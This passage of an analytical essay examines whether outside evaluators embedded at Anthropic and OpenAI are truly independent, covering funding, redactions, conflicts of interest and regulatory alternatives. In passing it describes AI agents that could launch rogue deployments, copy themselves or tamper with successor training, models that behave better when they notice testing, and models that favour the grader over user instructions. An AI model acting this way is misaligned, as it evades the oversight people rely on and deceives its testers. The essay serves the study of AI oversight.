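Only the Gujarat experiment had a proper comparison group. The other cases are famous partly because something went wrong, so they can suggest why reviews fail but not how often they do. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The GAO worked for Congress, took no money from the contractors and published its report, but one of its own analysts still accused it of bias.

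The four conditions also leave out a check that probably helped in Gujarat, where engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. Reviewers of human oversight rarely face such a check, but an organisation could arrange one. Before a review of an operator's ability to stop a drone, for example, a separate group could hide ten known faults in the system and the test records. If the reviewers found only two, their report that the operator could stop the drone would deserve much less trust than if they had found nine.

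## Are the outside evaluators now working inside AI companies independent?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's, work in their offices. The companies chose the evaluators and kept some control over what they may publish. An evaluator who wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company doesn't pay them.

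### Why testing the finished model was not enough

Outside evaluators used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which specialises in finding out whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three objections to this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

Developers often use a model internally long before they release it. During that time, a misaligned model could set up unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training, so a test just before release would come too late. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model and how staff respond to alarms. An evaluator with access only to the model can't examine those procedures. Models can also notice that someone is testing them, as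 Anthropic suspected of Claude Mythos 5.2, and may then behave better.

Apollo earns money from evaluations and offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so it gains if companies and governments decide they need embedded evaluators. But readers can check the first two arguments without trusting Apollo. A test in June can't prevent something a model did in March, and a copy of the model doesn't show whether anyone responded to the alarm.

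Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and use it, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This access matters for judging claims that human oversight is feasible. If a company says its staff can stop a misbehaving model, an embedded evaluator can find out who would have to do it, whether that person was on duty last weekend and how long it took the last time.

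### From pledges to contracts

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the idea of outside evaluators working inside AI companies prominent in a September essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His main proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), was that every frontier developer should give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same level of access.

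Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is a much weaker promise, because a company could keep it without giving anyone an employee's access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI presented its new agreements as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord but not the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

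Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. On 15 October, it announced that a team from METR had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It said it was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Assessors' terms differ considerably, even within one company.

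| Evaluator and company | Who pays the evaluator | What the evaluator may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free access to their models | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | METR publishes. Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's is the aim | No standard for reporting exists yet |
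| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing and workspace | A handful of models, selected tests and their records | Transluce edits its report. OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo's general policy is to ask for a market rate | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Apollo publishes two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

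EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but that it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. The company whose conduct is at issue can therefore apply a category such as "commercially sensitive" broadly.

METR can at least tell readers that evidence is missing. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table shows readers roughly how much of the argument is hidden, which makes it harder for the company to remove an awkward fact unnoticed.

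OpenAI's agreement with METR covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and it may set its own priorities within that run. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether OpenAI's training rewards models for undermining human control, whether models have tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

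Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the narrowest terms. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, checking how well the company's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand and decides on any request for further access. Transluce acknowledges that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access.

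Under these terms, Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results. The public therefore won't see the kind of evidence that embedded evaluators are supposed to provide, since Apollo's first objection to final testing was that models can do harm before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a warning about an unreleased model, but outsiders wouldn't know whether it had received one.

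OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some of these limits. An unreleased model is a valuable secret that evaluators could fail to protect. In August, METR disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer would be negligent to ignore the risk. That risk is a much stronger reason to require secure rooms and company laptops than to hide the conclusion that an unreleased model deceived its testers.

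### The evaluators' own standards

On 18 September, the same day that Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, an association of evaluation groups published an open letter about how such arrangements should work. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many of the more alarming claims about AI. They ask for evaluators who

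- are independent of the companies, with full control over their reports and no payment that depends on the findings;
- come from several organisations with different views and expertise;
- can publish their methods, evidence and terms, subject only to limited redactions, and speak freely to the company's board;
- have protection against retaliation, including funding that would survive an unflattering report;
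- have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

The signatories' first condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture appears not to meet it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also advises businesses and governments on adopting AI, so a finding that nobody can control the leading models would threaten far more of its work than this contract.

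Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Even if Anthropic paid the full $1 billion to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But Faculty, the much smaller AI business within Accenture that leads the work, could depend heavily on that money. The people whose jobs are at stake will write the report, as was true of the advisers who supported the Nimrod's safety case.

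Anthropic has acknowledged that money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, and says it pays them directly because neither exists yet. This counts slightly in its favor, since a company that controlled its evaluator would gain little by drawing attention to who pays. The statement also gives Anthropic a ready answer to criticism, so it would be more convincing if the company set a date for ending direct payment.

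The AI Evaluator Forum has also written a detailed standard, AEF-1, with a checklist of minimum operating conditions. The checklist covers, for example, whether the company controls the evaluator's finances and whether the evaluator's staff have conflicts of interest. METR has used it, and Transluce plans to use it to describe the conditions of its pilot. The checklist is useful for comparing contracts, but an evaluator can complete it honestly and still have seen only what the company selected.

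Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to grade that difference in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Their four levels of assurance run from audits of a system over a limited time to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. Transluce's pilot belongs near the bottom of such a scale, because OpenAI chooses the tests and records that Transluce will review. To move up, the pilot would need a way to detect omissions. For instance, evaluators could compare the training runs they have seen with the company's total use of computing power and ask what the rest was used for. Brundage now heads an institute that promotes AI auditing and would benefit from demand for stricter audits, but the reason for auditors to look for missing records holds regardless of that interest.

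Apollo Research generally asks its clients for a market rate, while METR relies on donations. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators deserve fair pay. Under these norms, Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

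Apollo's rules would stop a company from paying for a particular answer, but they don't remove the hope of repeat business, which the auditors in Gujarat also had. Donations replace that pressure with the donors' preferences, and they might stop if the public lost interest in AI. One advantage of Apollo's arrangement is that readers know who the client is and can guess what it wants.

### What employees may say

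Embedded evaluators are supposed to learn from conversations with staff, who know about problems that were never written down. At OpenAI, however, Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The rule prevents evaluators from publishing rumours. It also gives OpenAI some control over testimony about its own conduct. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for two days because it slowed training. If the logs are gone and OpenAI won't confirm the story, readers may learn only that Apollo couldn't settle a question about monitoring.

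OpenAI has dismissed three researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The accusation alone doesn't show whether they shared trade secrets or evidence of danger that OpenAI was holding back. Many companies would dismiss researchers for sharing trade secrets, but dismissing them for sharing evidence of danger would discourage the conversations that embedded evaluators need. In either case, an employee who has doubts about a safety test now has reason to be careful around visitors from METR.

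The open letter asks for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but it asks for protection against retaliation only for evaluators. Employees who anger the company may lose their salary and shares, not just a contract, as an evaluator might. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator without permission would help, as would a rule against disciplining anyone for an honest mistake about that list.

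### Shared donors, friends and careers

Contracts can't remove every tie between evaluators and developers, because the two groups draw on the same small community. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that this makes the evaluators' independence largely an appearance. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors have been major funders of work on AI risk.

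Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies under review were BP and Shell, and the evaluators depended on a charity funded by oil fortunes. The comparison shows why outsiders may be suspicious, but the oil industry has had a century to develop independent experts, while many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned at a company that builds them. Excluding all of them would leave evaluators who have no ties to the companies but might not recognise a rigged test.

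After some of the people behind the forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, listed five gaps in it:

- It asks whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, which misses people who have just left, recent consultants and anyone negotiating for a job.
- It rules out control by the company under assessment but not control by one of that company's competitors.
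- It is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, so a sister's shares might not count.
- It can't stop a company from using the promise of future access to influence an evaluator today.
- It lets an evaluator's donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

Other fields have closed some of these gaps. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines must count ties to makers of competing drugs as conflicts of interest, and anyone with such a conflict may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

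In one real case Bak-Coleman describes, an evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The answer on the checklist was still "no", because the evaluator didn't work for Anthropic yet. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide the conflict, but research on disclosure gives little reason to think that telling readers about a conflict removes its effect. Taking the evaluator off the assessment would have been a better remedy.

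Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire declined. The main audience for Goodfire's work at OpenAI will be the company's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work may be very useful, but it would make Goodfire a supplier of safety tools rather than an independent judge of whether they succeed.

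Gyges goes further and argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR itself has said that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't turn away a government examiner.

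METR defends its independence mainly by pointing to its funding. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI developers. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, so losing any one company's goodwill would not force it to close. But it uses a lot of free access to the companies' models, which a company could withdraw. One of its listed funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021. METR's rule about employees doesn't cover early investors.

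METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes. It sensibly has staff judge whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict. Staff have to imagine that person's answer, but they could easily find out by giving two groups of readers the same assessment, one with the details and one without, and comparing how much each group trusted it.

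### A political attack

The ties to effective altruism have also attracted cruder criticism. On 14 September, two days after Altman's pledge, Bass (2026) claimed on X to have found a "regulatory capture machine" and called for Congress to investigate. Bass alleged that the foundation Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares and is the dominant funder of a network that includes METR. According to Bass, METR can't risk harming Anthropic because of this funding, and other groups in the network spread fear of AI to create demand for regulation.

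The post doesn't prove that any evaluator changed a finding. Its claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" contradicts METR's statement about its funding. METR doesn't name Good Ventures among its supporters, but its list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, whose original donors are harder to trace. Disclosing every donor who gives above a certain amount, along with those donors' large holdings in AI companies, would settle much of this and also close the fifth gap on Bak-Coleman's list.

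Bass describes people who profit from convincing the public that AI is dangerous, and exposing them would suit opponents of regulation. That is a reason to check Bass's figures, as one would check a company's. Bak-Coleman raises the same underlying question about donors' holdings more carefully.

### Which way would the ties push a finding?

A listener usually knows which way a vendor's claims are likely to be biased and can correct for it. This is harder with the evaluators, because their ties create pressure to lean in several directions, and critics don't always say which direction they mean.

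An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to find that its models are under control, and so does an organisation that wants to be invited back. A donor with Anthropic shares would also prefer good news, though an accident could destroy the shares' value. Donors who fear a catastrophe give evaluators a reason to find danger, as they do for other safety researchers. Many evaluators chose the work because they were already worried about AI, so they may also be more likely to see danger in an ambiguous result.

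Pressure from donors and pressure from host companies can't simply cancel out, because they affect different statements. An evaluator may issue alarming warnings about AI in general, which please worried donors and offend no particular company, while being lenient towards the company that has to renew its access. Readers therefore have reason to be more sceptical of an evaluator's general warnings and of its reassurances about its host, and to give more weight to its specific criticisms of the host.

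Evaluators also share a stake in concluding that AI companies can be kept safe if evaluators get enough access and money. They would lose their work if checking turned out to be either unnecessary or impossible. Cotra works at METR, yet *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) comes surprisingly close to saying that checking is impossible. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Models may also have learned to do well on the tests without becoming safer. Because these doubts apply to Cotra's own employer, they are more persuasive than the same doubts from a company that wanted to avoid inspection. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that standards don't rest on private judgements.

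That would also help to measure the bias. A company could give the same files to two teams, one drawn from the AI safety community and the other from fields such as aviation safety or accident investigation, with a few technical advisers whom both teams accept. If the teams consistently disagreed about how well staff could control the models, the direction of the difference would be evidence of how the first team's ties affect its findings. The difference might also reflect something the second team failed to understand, so the teams would need to explain each disagreement in writing.

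### What the evaluators have found so far

Most of the embedded work has just begun, but METR has had unusual access to several companies for some time. In March 2026, a METR employee finished spending three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and private information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This finding concerns human oversight, and none of the companies had an obvious interest in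 an outsider publishing it.

This record counts against the idea that METR merely approves what its hosts say, as does its disagreement in November with Anthropic's claim to be below its own warning threshold. A sceptic can reply that METR agreed with the company's overall rating each time, and that criticism of the reasoning harms a company much less than a finding that would delay a product. But an independent evaluator would also be expected to accept the ratings and criticise the reasoning if the risk really was low and the arguments for that were careless. METR's independence will be easier to judge after it has told a company that a model is too dangerous to use, particularly if the company disagrees.

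Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also produced some uncomfortable results. They found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what they think the grader wants over the user's instructions. But in a joint project, the company has a say in the questions and usually shares the credit. Apollo will now assess models from a developer whose safety training it helped test, and it may find it awkward to conclude that the earlier tests missed something.

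Evaluators who have access to a system may still lack the expertise to judge it. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has warned that reviewers need knowledge suited to the system under review, and that results are hard to compare when each group uses its own methods. An AI agent's performance also depends on the software around the model, and a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who examined only the model might therefore misjudge what the agent's supervisors would have to deal with. The demand for broader expertise is reasonable, though it could bring Hugging Face work, since the company may become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

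### Inspectors, licences and a common fund

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, and Bak-Coleman traces the idea to resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. Unlike METR, those inspectors have a legal right to be there, so the bank or power company can't choose a friendlier inspector or withhold the next invitation. A similar right for AI evaluators would deal with future access, a gap in AEF-1 that a private code of conduct can't close.

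But governments have their own interests, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. An inspector who answered to the same administration might face pressure to be harsh to one company and lenient to another. Governments also struggle to match the salaries at AI companies, so inspectors could easily come to hope for jobs at the companies they inspect. An agency with secure funding, fixed terms for its leaders and a ban on taking such jobs for several years after leaving would reduce these risks.

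Another proposal would leave the checking to private organisations under government licence. Fathom, a nonprofit whose chief executive signed the open letter, promotes these "independent verification organisations". The government would set safety goals, the licensed organisations would check companies against them, and companies that passed would gain some legal protection. The organisations could hire specialists more quickly than a government agency could, and could lose their licences for poor work.

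If companies could choose their verifier, though, verifiers would have a reason to compete on leniency. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US federal regulator, had a similar incentive because it was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and large lenders could move to it from other regulators. Countrywide, a giant mortgage lender, did so in 2007. Two other big lenders under the office's supervision, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, collapsed the following year, and Congress later abolished the office. Legal protection would make leniency even more valuable to companies, because a lenient certificate could then shield them from lawsuits.

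A common fund would change who pays evaluators without requiring a new inspectorate. If developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid in 0.1% of it, the fund would have $100 million a year, enough to support several evaluators of roughly METR's present size or smaller. No single developer could punish an evaluator by refusing to pay. But the industry would still gain when the public believes that people can control AI, so a board appointed by the developers might favour evaluators who were reassuring about all of them.

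Whoever runs the fund would also have to assign the evaluators. There are too few qualified groups for a lottery like Gujarat's, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A lottery could still decide which group examines which part of a company, and the fund could pay to train more evaluators. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A proposal under which Anthropic gave up the right to choose its own evaluators, or to decide which passages fall into a redaction category, would be better evidence of its intentions than another billion dollars, because the company would lose some control.
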